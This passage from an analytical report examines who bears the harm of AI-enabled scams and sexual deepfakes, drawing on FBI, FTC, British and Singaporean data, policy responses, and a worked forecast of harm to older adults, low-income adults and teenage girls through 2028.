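These figures fit the alternative in which offenders use cheaper tools to target richer people. But AI may not be the main reason. Cryptocurrency makes large sums easier to collect with or without AI, and it was involved in 56% of the losses that older people reported to the FBI in 2025.

The typical loss is still small. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) notes that most of the losses older people reported were under $1,000. Supporting the prediction requires evidence that the typical loss has fallen, but complaint data would barely show such a change. Suppose a million more Americans each lost $100 to cheap AI scams last year. At the reporting rate Gallup found for such sums, they would file about 30,000 complaints and report $3 million in losses. Adding those complaints to the FBI's 2025 figures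 would lower the average loss by only 3%.

Even after correcting for unreported losses, the FTC can only estimate that older people lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how many victims don't report their losses or how much those victims lost.

The evidence therefore supports half of the prediction. Total losses are rising, and the growth in complaints is mainly in large losses, but it is still unknown whether the typical loss is falling. If Gallup asked the same questions again in a few years, its median loss of $500 would be a good baseline.

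### People who lose money more than once

Some people lose money to scams repeatedly, and more often than chance would explain. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults had lost money to a scam during their adult lives, and 10% had done so more than once. If scams struck at random and everyone faced the same risk, only about 3% would have lost money more than once. The Understanding America Survey shows a similar pattern over a single year. A third of its respondents had experienced fraud or a scam, and 10.6% had experienced more than one, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

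One possible explanation is that some people are at higher risk all along, because of how they live or how readily they trust strangers. Another is that the first loss attracts offenders, who learn that the person pays. Age differences alone could explain some of the lifetime figure, since older adults have had more years to lose money, but this hardly affects the one-year figure.

Income seems to matter more than age in who experiences fraud repeatedly. Bera found that the average age was about 51 both for people with one recent experience of fraud and for people with several. But people with incomes under $50,000 made up 45% of those with several experiences and 38% of those with one. This implies that about 36% of the poorer victims had more than one experience in the year, compared with 30% of the rest.

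Recovery scams are the clearest case of offenders seeking out people who have already lost money, because only those people have losses to recover. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams in 2025 and publishes the complainants' ages alongside those of people who lost money to fake cryptocurrency investments.

| Age | Cryptocurrency investment fraud complaints | Recovery scam complaints | Recovery complaints per 100 investment complaints |
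|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 629 | 106 | 17 |
| 20 to 29 | 4,627 | 841 | 18 |
| 30 to 39 | 8,576 | 1,511 | 18 |
| 40 to 49 | 10,750 | 1,977 | 18 |
| 50 to 59 | 9,856 | 1,706 | 17 |
| 60 and over | 13,685 | 2,529 | 18 |

People aged 60 and over filed the most complaints about recovery scams, but only because they were also the largest group of investment fraud victims. The ratio of recovery scam complaints to investment fraud victims is almost the same at every age. This suggests that recovery scammers choose people by their earlier loss, with little regard for age. The comparison is rough, because some victims of recovery scams first lost money in an earlier year or to another kind of fraud.

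The prediction was that attacks which still take effort would concentrate on the most susceptible people, especially earlier victims. Attacks do concentrate on them, and offenders exploit this through recovery scams, but nobody has shown that AI has increased the concentration. To find out, researchers would have to follow victims for several years and record how often offenders contacted them before and after their first loss.

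## How protection changes who is attacked

Two people with the same savings and public profile can face different risks because one has a more careful bank. In the break-even formula, V* = c/s + k, a capable guardian can raise the cost of each attempt (c), lower the share of attempts that succeed (s), or make cash-out more expensive (k). For example, an email filter mainly lowers s, while a bank that closes money mules' accounts raises k.

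Guardians that block attempts, such as message filters, matter less when attempts are cheap. In the earlier example, an attempt costs 20 cents, one in a hundred succeeds, and cash-out costs $100, so the offender breaks even on a victim who yields $120. A filter that halves the success rate raises that break-even value only to $140, whereas doubling the cost of cash-out raises it to $220. The filter also halves the number of victims per thousand messages, but the offender can make up for that by sending twice as many. As AI makes attempts cheaper, who is worth attacking therefore depends more on who guards the money.

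Large organizations can afford protection that households can't, because much of the cost is fixed. A security team that costs $1 million a year comes to $100 per employee at a firm of 10,000 people, but a family would pay the whole million. Murphy and Stone describe leading technology companies that trust nothing on their own networks by default and look for flaws in other companies' software. They also cite a British survey in which only 19% of businesses had given staff any security training in the past year.

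Households rely mostly on banks, phone companies, platforms and governments for protection, and people who try to buy more may be deceived again. In October, the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service, alleging that it misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the business.

### Banks and the duty to repay victims

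Britain has gone furthest in making banks responsible for scams in which the victim sends the money, known there as authorised push payment fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to repay eligible individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This gives banks a reason to stop the payment, though it takes nothing from the offender. The rule changed more for receiving banks, which previously had little to lose when a fraudster used one of their accounts.

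Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of APP scams in the rule's first year was about 21%, or £73 million a year, below the 2023 average. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five that received the most fraud relative to their business cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that received the least cut it by at most 23%. Part of this difference may be chance, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. But Frontier Economics thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the true effect was larger. The estimate is a poor guide to the effect on investment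 scams, which cause the largest losses, because victims can take a year or more to report them.

Many victims still have no right to repayment because the rule leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a person's own accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, and nearly a third were out of scope. On the fairer comparison, the share of lost money that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator also compares 88% with 61% in 2024, which overstates the improvement because the 88% excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

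People who lose small sums get less from the rule because firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim. Someone who loses £90 can get nothing back, while someone who loses £9,000 gets nearly all of it. Firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary repayment scheme made the deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had. They also repaid only 21% to 45% of losses, compared with 48% to 94% at the others, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap. A victim's chance of repayment therefore depends partly on which bank they use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and half of victims asked for their money back.

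The number of scam payments fell at first, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as sales of goods that never arrive. The break-even formula predicts this if AI makes it worthwhile to steal small sums, but some fraudsters seem to have begun asking for several small payments instead of one large one, which would increase the count without adding victims. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation for December 2026 on the regulator's planned changes.

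Hong Kong's police try to reach victims before they finish paying, by studying the transactions of mule accounts to work out who is sending money to them. According to the Hong Kong government, the police intervened successfully in 4,060 cases in 2025 and intercepted HK$480 million. They had intercepted about HK$186 million in 2024, so the increase was about HK$294 million, or 29% of the HK$1.03 billion fall in losses in 2025. The government credits the scheme with nearly half of that fall, but only the increase in interceptions can explain a fall from one year to the next. The average interception in 2025 was worth around HK$118,000 (US$15,000), so the scheme seems to help mainly people who are about to lose a lot.

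### Phone companies, platforms and AI companies

Phone companies can protect anyone offenders reach by call or text, including people who have never installed an app. Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, reports that Chinese authorities have blocked 3.6 billion scam calls and 3.3 billion scam texts since 2025. Most of the blocked calls would probably have deceived nobody, so these totals measure effort rather than the number of people protected. They also don't cover people whom fraudsters reach elsewhere, and 66% of cases in China now begin on social networks, shopping sites, games and similar platforms.

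Platforms could protect their users by checking who buys advertisements, but they earn money from the advertisers they would have to turn away. A July 2026 statement by the Consumer Federation of America cites a Reuters investigation of internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta reportedly told staff not to take any action that would threaten more than 0.15% of revenue. If that limit applied to a whole year, staff could have removed only about 1.5% of these advertisements, by value. The federation is suing Meta, so it has a reason to favor the most damaging reading of the documents.

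Advertising systems can select a fraudster's targets, a task Herley thought fraudsters would find very hard, by showing each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. A fraudster who buys advertising can therefore reach susceptible people without knowing anything about them. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on whether its rule against impersonation should cover these practices, according to Newsroom America. A bill in Congress would require platforms to verify their advertisers.

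An AI company's restrictions protect rich and poor alike, but only from offenders who use its product and can't get round the safeguards. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) cites studies that found the safeguards of popular products fairly easy to evade. Offenders can also run smaller models on their own computers, as the researchers at the German university did for their phishing test. Restrictions should therefore work best against weakly motivated people, such as many of those who used Grok to undress strangers in images. Companies can also identify users after they offend. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them.

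### Removal laws and schools

Victims of fake sexual images depend mostly on the websites where the images appear. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

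The removal duty helps only people who know that an image exists and where to find it. It can't help a girl whose classmates pass around a phone with the image on it. The FTC (2026) has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, objecting that they had no process for removing images, but it did not order them to stop making images. Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law. Masnick, a technology writer who dislikes both the tools and Musk, considers the law far too broad to be constitutional.

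Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied whether people posted fewer sexual deepfakes when the threat of enforcement first appeared. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated how many deepfakes users would have posted without the two events from posts of other pornography on the same sites, which the events should not have affected. Deepfake posts stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and in some cases new contributors appeared.

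Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than shrank. Their results rule out a large deterrent effect on these sites, but the evidence that activity moved is weaker. Image generators improved during those months, which would increase deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and on one site the rise began before either event. That site also accepts only images of people who are at least somewhat famous, so its posts are weak evidence of the risk to private individuals. The data end eight months before platforms were required to start removing images, so they can't show whether that requirement works.

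Schools are better placed than websites to act when the offender is another pupil. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how people make and share fake nudes, cites an NBC News report about a Beverly Hills middle school that expelled five students over them. If expulsion is likely, it could easily deter a pupil who would otherwise make one on a dare. But a school can act only if somebody tells it, and most of the teenage victims Thorn surveyed had not told their school. Schools also have no power over a stranger who takes a pupil's photograph from the internet. No evaluations seem to compare schools with different policies, so the deterrent effect is a guess.

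### Whether protected offences simply move

Protecting one target seems to push crime onto others only some of the time. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that had tried to make particular offences harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Offences seemed to have moved in 26% of these checks. In 27%, the project seemed to have reduced crime beyond what it protected, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 evaluations with enough detail to compare the amounts, less crime moved, on average, than the project had prevented.

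The table, from a guide by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of the checks.

| Type of change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The reassuring average depends heavily on changes of place, which account for almost half of the checks. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) also found that crime was more likely to fall in neighbouring areas than to move there. In the checks on every other type of change, displacement was more common than diffusion. For changes of target, which determine who becomes a victim instead, displacement turned up in 26 checks and diffusion in 19. The difference is small, and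 the reviewers counted any evidence consistent with either effect, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Displacement is likely to be greater online. According to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders who want money are more likely to look for new targets than those who act from emotion, and they usually stay close to places and methods they know. A burglar may give up if he has to travel to an unfamiliar suburb, whereas a fraudster's obstacle is having to learn a new script, language or way of collecting money. AI makes the first two much easier to learn. The guide also warns that evaluators can miss offenders who switch to internet fraud, so some apparent successes against street crime may have increased fraud.

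The benefits of protection can spread to other people online too. When a bank closes a money mule's account, it also protects customers of other banks who would have sent money to it.

British data are consistent with partial displacement. Losses to scam payments sent abroad, which the repayment rule doesn't cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. If the whole increase came from displacement, it would offset a little over half of the £73 million fall at home, though this comparison is rough because the two figures date scams differently. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule took effect, and many of them are included in the data that show the overall fall. Frontier Economics could not work out how much of either increase the rule had caused.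 Any victims whom the rule did push into these payments lose the right to repayment.

In Singapore, scams and cybercrime fell by 24.8% in 2025 and scam losses by about 18%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The police partly credit a law that requires large platforms to disrupt scams. Cases on TikTok rose by 37.8% while cases on every other platform fell. Some scammers may have moved to TikTok, or TikTok may have gained users. The cases that disappeared from other platforms can't all have moved, because there were nearly 14,000 fewer cases overall.

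The median loss in Singapore rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644, contrary to the prediction that the typical loss will fall. Protection could explain the rise. Online shopping scams and fake-friend calls both declined significantly, and if measures against high-volume scams prevent many small losses, the remaining victims will have lost more on average.

### Whether regulation in China reduced AI fraud

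*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk*, the study of 167 incidents, presents China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce people's exposure to AI fraud. The most obvious candidate for this regulation is a set of rules that took effect on 10 January 2023 and effectively banned using generative AI to impersonate or deceive. But DailyAI's *AI-related fraud on the rise in China* (2023) described a surge in such fraud less than five months later. Police figures for all telecom and online fraud show continuous year-on-year falls only from October 2025, almost three years after the rules began.

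The study can't include more than a few incidents from China in most years, so a change in what Chinese newspapers chose or were free to report could produce an apparent decline.

If fraud did fall, other measures China was taking at the time may have contributed. Yang lists inspections of telecom companies, stricter identity checks for phone users, action against nearly 200 million high-risk phone cards, and the transfer of about 58,000 suspects from abroad since 2025. Authorities also stopped or froze suspicious payments worth 217 billion yuan ($32 billion). None of these measures is specific to AI. Crime overall was also falling, with recorded cases down 12.8% in 2025 and theft, robbery and fraud together down 21.2% (The Star, *China records 12.8% drip in criminal cases*, 2026).

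Fraudsters have adapted to the payment controls by persuading victims to withdraw cash or buy gold, phones or watches, and then send or hand over the items. Collecting a gold bar costs more than receiving a transfer, so fraudsters should need to steal more from each victim to break even. That should protect people with little to lose more than people with savings.

Part of the decline may also have come from gangs switching to victims in other countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to scrutinize China, argues that gangs learned from Chinese crackdowns to leave Chinese victims alone. In 2021 China's highest court issued an opinion on fraud that mentioned only victims inside the country, and gangs soon turned to foreigners. The court made clear in 2024 that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, but foreign victims seldom complain to Chinese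 police. At least 40 court cases have since involved operations inside China aimed at foreigners. In one, four men in Jiangxi province targeted only Japanese men.

The commission is openly hostile to the Chinese government, but gangs would have good reason to behave as it describes. Translation software also makes it easy for them to switch to a less protected population. The same crackdown could therefore lower the risk for a pensioner in Shanghai and raise it for one in Osaka.

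AI fraud still occurs in China. The OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Cause Financial Harm in China* (2026) describes recent cases whose victims included older people and job seekers. Fraud against people in China has probably fallen, but the evidence that AI regulation caused the fall is very weak.

### Whether defensive AI will offset cheaper attacks

The World Economic Forum's *AI is supercharging a global cyber fraud crisis* (2026) argues for using AI to detect fraud, check identities and monitor systems. Banks are a promising place to start because they process millions of payments, so software that learns to recognise fraud can protect every customer at once, including those who have never heard of voice cloning. Falling AI prices reduce costs for banks as well as for offenders. Britain's repayment rule gives banks another reason to spend the money. In a Frontier Economics inquiry, 12 of 23 payment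 firms said they used outside companies to help fight these scams.

However, banks face the problem that Herley described for fraudsters, because they too are looking for something rare. Before the British rule, scams took about £181 of every £1 million people sent. Suppose software stopped 90% of the scam money and, by mistake, 0.1% of honest payments. Out of every £1 million, it would stop £163 of fraud and about £1,000 of honest money, or about £6 of honest money for every £1 of fraud. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why banks can't block everything that looks slightly odd. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fall mainly on riskier payments, such as those involving cryptocurrency or foreign accounts, and on customers who may be vulnerable, so the people with the most protection may also face the most delays.

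Small organizations are likely to benefit later than large ones. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, further spending helps the attacker, who needs to find only one flaw the defender has missed. At high levels it helps the defender, who can eventually find nearly every flaw. A large technology company may already have reached the second stage, while a dental practice with no security staff is still in the first. The World Economic Forum cites a survey in which 46% of small and medium-sized firms reported critical skills shortages. Companies also tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack, so many will buy better defences after they have already lost customers' data.

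How much individuals benefit depends on whether the firm handling their payment has good software and a reason to stop the payment. Someone who buys gift cards or feeds cash into a cryptocurrency machine may get no warning from their bank. Software that detects fakes helps victims of sexual image abuse even less, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

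## Forecasting each group's share of the harm

The break-even value shows who has become worth attacking. It doesn't show how many of those people offenders will attack, or how much harm they will do. A forecast needs those numbers too. For any group, over one year:

expected harm = N × a × s × h

Here N is the number of people in the group, a is the average number of serious attempts each person receives, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and h is the average harm from a success. A serious attempt is one that reaches the person and could harm them, so an email that a spam filter deletes doesn't count. A group's share of the harm is its total divided by the total for all groups. If attempts double for every group, the shares stay the same, so a forecast of shares depends on whether AI changes these terms more for some groups than for others.

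Murray and colleagues multiplied four similar terms in their models of cyberattacks. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the key factor. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the same caution applies to the worked example below.

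| Term | What informs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group (N) | Census counts | Little |
| Serious attempts per person (a) | Scattered counts, such as requests for fake images on one forum | Any count by the target's age, sex or income |
| Success rate (s) | Experiments that count clicks | The share of attempts that end in a loss |
| Harm per success (h) | Complaints and surveys, for money | Rare large losses, and most harm other than money |

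Surveys measure the number of successes per person (a × s), but can't separate attempts per person (a) from the success rate (s). Gallup found that about 6% of American adults lost money to a scam in 2025. If every attempt were an email like those Heiding and Lermen sent to older volunteers, 4.5% of the emails would bring a click. At the median conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from marketing, about 0.1% of the emails would bring a payment, so each person would have to receive 57 a year to produce the 6%. If an attempt instead means a conversation that the target has already joined, four a year with a success rate of 1.5% would also produce the 6%. The distinction matters for a forecast because AI may raise attempts while lowering the success rate.

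### A worked forecast for 2028

The example covers three groups in the United States: adults over 60, adults aged 18 to 59 in households with incomes under $50,000, and girls aged 13 to 17. It starts from 2025, the latest year with reasonable data, and keeps the population fixed. The population figures are rounded, and a star marks any other assumed figure.

| Input | Over 60 | Low income, 18 to 59 | Girls, 13 to 17 |
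|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 million | 50 million* | 10 million |
| Successes per person, 2025 | 6% | 6% to 9%* | 0.5% to 3%* |
| Attempts in 2028, relative to 2025 | 1 to 3 times* | 1 to 5 times* | 0.7 to 4 times* |
| Success rate in 2028, relative to 2025 | 0.4 to 1.25 times* | 0.4 to 1.25 times* | Unchanged* |
| Average loss, 2025 | $2,700 to $24,000 | $500 to $2,500* | Not used |
| Average loss in 2028, relative to 2025 | 0.7 to 1.4 times* | 0.5 to 1 times* | Not used |
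| Successes causing severe hardship or distress, 2025 | 15% to 29%* | 22% to 35%* | 20% to 60%* |
| The same share in 2028, relative to 2025 | Unchanged* | 0.6 to 1 times* | Unchanged* |

For people over 60, the 6% is Gallup's rate for all adults, which varied little with age. The average loss is the FTC's estimate of the group's total losses, $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, divided by the 4.9 million victims that the 6% implies. Attempts rise less in this group than among poorer adults because most older people with savings were already profitable targets.

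The baseline data for low-income adults are weaker because the FBI's tables divide victims by age, not income. Gallup found that scams were slightly more common in poorer households, and that severe hardship followed 28% of scams in households with incomes under $80,000. Attempts against this group could grow most, since cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to steal smaller sums, but they might not grow at all if turning a successful attack into money stays expensive. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they left out the work of turning a click into money. A fivefold rise in attempts may therefore be a less cautious estimate than their figure suggests.

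The success rate could rise or fall. Tailored emails drew somewhat less than twice as many clicks as generic ones in the German university experiment, but extra attempts will tend to reach less promising targets, and banks and the public may become more suspicious.

For teenage girls, a successful attempt is one that produces a fake sexual image the girl knows about. Between 2% and 5% of American girls told Thorn that someone had made such an image of them at some point, and UNICEF's one-year figures for boys and girls together reach 4% in the worst-affected countries. The yearly range is a guess based on those surveys. Unlike attempts at fraud, attempts to make these images could fall, because many of the people who make them have weak motives and might stop if the tools became harder to use. No survey has measured how many girls suffer serious distress, so the range for serious distress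 is little more than a placeholder.

Multiplying all the lowest figures together, and then all the highest, would make the forecast too wide, because the terms are unlikely to reach their extremes together. A better approximation takes the middle of a range from L to U as √(L × U) and its width as w = ln(U/L). The middles multiply, and the combined width is:

W = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The final range runs from the middle estimate divided by e^(W/2) to the middle estimate multiplied by e^(W/2). Each term's share of the uncertainty is its w² divided by the sum of w² across all terms. The average loss in 2025 and its change by 2028 count as one term. Successes in 2025 count as a separate term because they combine attempts with the success rate.

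| Group and harm | 2025, middle | 2028, middle | 2028, range | Largest source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, money | $40 billion | $48 billion | $12 billion to $195 billion | Average loss (68%) |
| Over 60, severe hardship | 1.0 million people | 1.3 million | 0.5 to 3.0 million | Success rate (44%) |
| Low income, money | $4.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.2 billion to $17 billion | Average loss (43%) |
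| Low income, severe hardship | 1.0 million people | 1.2 million | 0.4 to 3.6 million | Attempts (57%) |
| Girls, fake images | 120,000 girls | 200,000 | 59,000 to 720,000 | Successes in 2025 (51%) |
| Girls, serious distress | 42,000 girls | 71,000 | 18,000 to 280,000 | Successes in 2025 (43%) |

In the middle estimates for 2025, older people lose about ten times as much money as low-income working-age adults, but about the same number of people in each group suffer severe hardship from a scam. Since the low-income group is smaller, its members are about 1.6 times as likely to suffer such hardship.

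In the middle estimate, successful frauds against the low-income group increase by 58% by 2028, compared with 22% for people over 60. The low-income group still loses less money in total, because each additional loss is small. A forecast in dollars would therefore miss most of the change that the break-even formula predicts.

Money is an even worse measure for teenage girls. People under 20 of both sexes reported only $1.3 million in sextortion losses in 2025, so teenage girls would look almost unharmed in dollar terms. Adding their distress to the other groups' losses would require putting a dollar value on humiliation, and that value alone would determine how the groups rank. The harm to each of the three groups therefore has to be forecast separately rather than as a share of one total.

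The term researchers know least about contributes most to the uncertainty, and it may not be the one AI changes most. The percentages depend on the assumed ranges. If attempts against older people could grow tenfold instead of threefold, the number of attempts would add about as much uncertainty as the average loss. The method treats the terms as independent, but attempts and success rates probably move in opposite directions, which would make the true ranges somewhat narrower. Email providers and phone companies could improve the fraud forecasts by publishing how many scam attempts reach customers of different ages. A survey of how many girls become victims in a single year would do the most to improve the forecast for girls.

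### How earlier forecasts have held up

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to increase the number of attackers, the rate of attacks and the range of worthwhile targets. They drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered technology that was available or plausible within five years. Their main example was spear phishing. They argued that if software did the research and writing, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, perhaps without speaking the target's language, and become "less discriminate in their choice of targets".

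Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become more finely targeted, for example at people with high net worth, and suggested that criminals would use large datasets to estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay. Both predictions can be true, but they have opposite implications for someone with little money. They gave no rates or probabilities to show which effect they expected to be larger.

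A fictional ransomware scenario comes closest to identifying a group of victims. In it, tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to recover their data. Most older phones and laptops are vulnerable, while fully updated systems mostly resist the attack. Such an attack would presumably hit people who can't afford to replace their devices, though the scenario is an illustration and not a forecast.

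Their predictions about what AI could do have held up well. Scam workers now use language models to write in languages they don't speak, and listeners often accept cloned voices as real. Mass spear phishing costs a few cents per message, but Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found personal details in fewer than a tenth of the real phishing emails they examined. The prediction that attackers would become less selective about their targets therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed.

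University College London published a ranking of AI-enabled crimes in 2020, based on a workshop the year before with 31 people from universities, companies and government. They rated 18 crimes on harm, criminal profit, how achievable each was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organizers then combined the ratings into one score:

score = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

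A crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. Audio and video impersonation came first, with the example of a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to an elderly parent. Tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail were also among the six crimes of greatest concern. Such impersonation calls now happen, but the FBI recorded only about $5 million in losses to "distress" scams in 2025, so the ranking has been a better guide to what AI would make possible than to which crimes would cause the largest losses.

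The ranking was a poor guide to harm against women and girls. None of its 18 categories was about fake sexual images of private individuals. AI-assisted stalking, which included abuse by partners, ranked among the crimes of least concern because each offence focuses on one person and the participants saw no way to commit it at scale. Grok's users later showed that abuse of individuals can happen at enormous scale when many people each choose a victim. The ranking covers up to 15 years, so some of its other predictions could still come true.

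The best-known forecast comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which projected in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Its analysts scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for exposure to AI and assumed a growth rate for each. They put overall growth at 32% a year, which would produce about $37 billion rather than $40 billion. Their conservative projection was closer to $22 billion, according to Biometric Update.

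So far, losses have stayed close to the higher path. The FBI's total was $16.6 billion in 2024, according to Equipment Finance News, and $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth of 32% a year from Deloitte's starting point would have given $16.2 billion and $21.4 billion. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would now have to grow 38% a year, but they grew 26% in 2025. At that rate they would reach about $33 billion. They will pass the conservative figure unless growth almost stops.

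Losses could reach the forecast total without AI being the reason. Deloitte expected losses from email fraud to reach about $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. The FBI put losses from business email compromise, its closest category, at $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3 billion in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple in two years to match that forecast. Investment fraud, in which cryptocurrency plays a large part, reached $8.6 billion and contributed far more to the total than business email compromise did.

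Deloitte's 2024 projection did not divide victims by age or income. In a later forecast, Deloitte expects US losses from payments that scammers trick victims into making to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, with a high scenario of $18.2 billion. In its 2024 data, people aged 60 and over bore about 85% of the tech-support losses for which the victim's age was known, while younger adults were disproportionately victims of fake jobs, online shopping scams and demands for advance fees. The forecast doesn't project how those shares will change.

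### What 272 experts said about vulnerability

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants assessed 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees, highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They also rated the finance and insurance sector highly vulnerable to fraud.

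These ratings help little with the groups in the worked forecast, because a pensioner, a cleaner and a schoolgirl all count as "affected stakeholders". One risk category also combined fraud, blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, so the experts could not rate older people as more vulnerable to fraud and girls as more vulnerable to sexual images. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity to a risk. That definition overlaps with the forecast's terms for attempts and harm, but a vulnerability rating doesn't estimate either one.

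The panel may also have missed some differences between victims. About 68% of the experts were men, 79% came from Europe or North America, and they rated only risks they said they knew about. Some of their disagreements are still useful because researchers could test them by measuring success rates. One expert argued that chief executives and programmers are as easy to manipulate as anyone else. Another rated property rental and sales as far more vulnerable than most of the panel did, because large sums pass between many small agents, tenants and buyers.

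### Other explanations for rising losses

Losses have grown while AI has become cheaper, but several other changes could have produced the same trend, and more than one of them probably contributed.

Victims may simply have become more willing to complain. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 and 1,008,597 in 2025, a rise of 17%, according to HSToday. Losses rose by 26%, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. People report small losses least often, so greater willingness to complain should mostly add small losses and pull the average down. The average rose instead, which suggests that reporting is not the whole explanation, though people with large losses may also have become more willing to report them. Repeating Gallup's survey would be a better test, because it asked people both whether they had lost money and whether they had told the authorities. If reporting explains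 the trend, the share who tell the authorities should rise while the share who lose money stays at about 6%.

The FBI's count of AI-tagged complaints will be especially hard to interpret. The FBI began tracking AI in 2025, as Techlicious notes, so any increase in 2026 could come from more use of AI, more awareness of it, or staff asking about it more often.

People may also be spending more time where offenders can reach them. Researchers could test this by recording the same people's hours on dating platforms, social media and other sites for several years. If losses rise among people whose habits haven't changed, more time online can't be the reason. In the Grok episode, the surge came within days while the images stayed free, so neither time online nor price can explain it.

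Cryptocurrency is the strongest rival to AI as an explanation for the growth in investment fraud, because it makes victims' money easier to collect. According to ASIS International, it was involved in 72% of investment fraud complaints in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion. Investment fraud without cryptocurrency accounted for about $1.4 billion. If easier collection explains the growth, frauds in which victims pay by bank transfer, cheque or gift card should have grown little. If AI explains it by making persuasion easier, those frauds should have grown too, especially where victims need a long conversation before they pay. Yearly figures for each type of fraud, broken down by payment method, would settle much of this question.

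Criminal organizations have also grown. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams* relays INTERPOL's estimate of global losses in 2025 and describes scam centres with thousands of workers. With or without AI, a large gang can train staff, share lists of targets and launder money more cheaply than a small one. If the growth of these gangs is the main cause, the largest groups should take a growing share of scam revenue, and losses should fall in the countries they target after police close their compounds. If AI is the main cause, newcomers and small groups should take a growing share, and gangs that lose workers should still manage the same number of conversations. Investigators could use cryptocurrency records to check whether revenue is shifting to the largest groups, although one gang can use thousands of wallets.

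The most convincing test would compare an offence that AI made easier with a similar one that it did not. Fraudsters could already write decent English, but AI made it much easier to write to people in less common languages. Changes in reporting, cryptocurrency and larger gangs should affect both groups in roughly the same way. If romance fraud doubled against English speakers and tripled against speakers of a small language over the same period, the additional growth, a factor of 1.5, would therefore be a reasonable estimate of the effect of easier translation. Researchers would first have to check that fraud against the two groups had followed similar trends before language models improved, and that neither group had gained better protection since.

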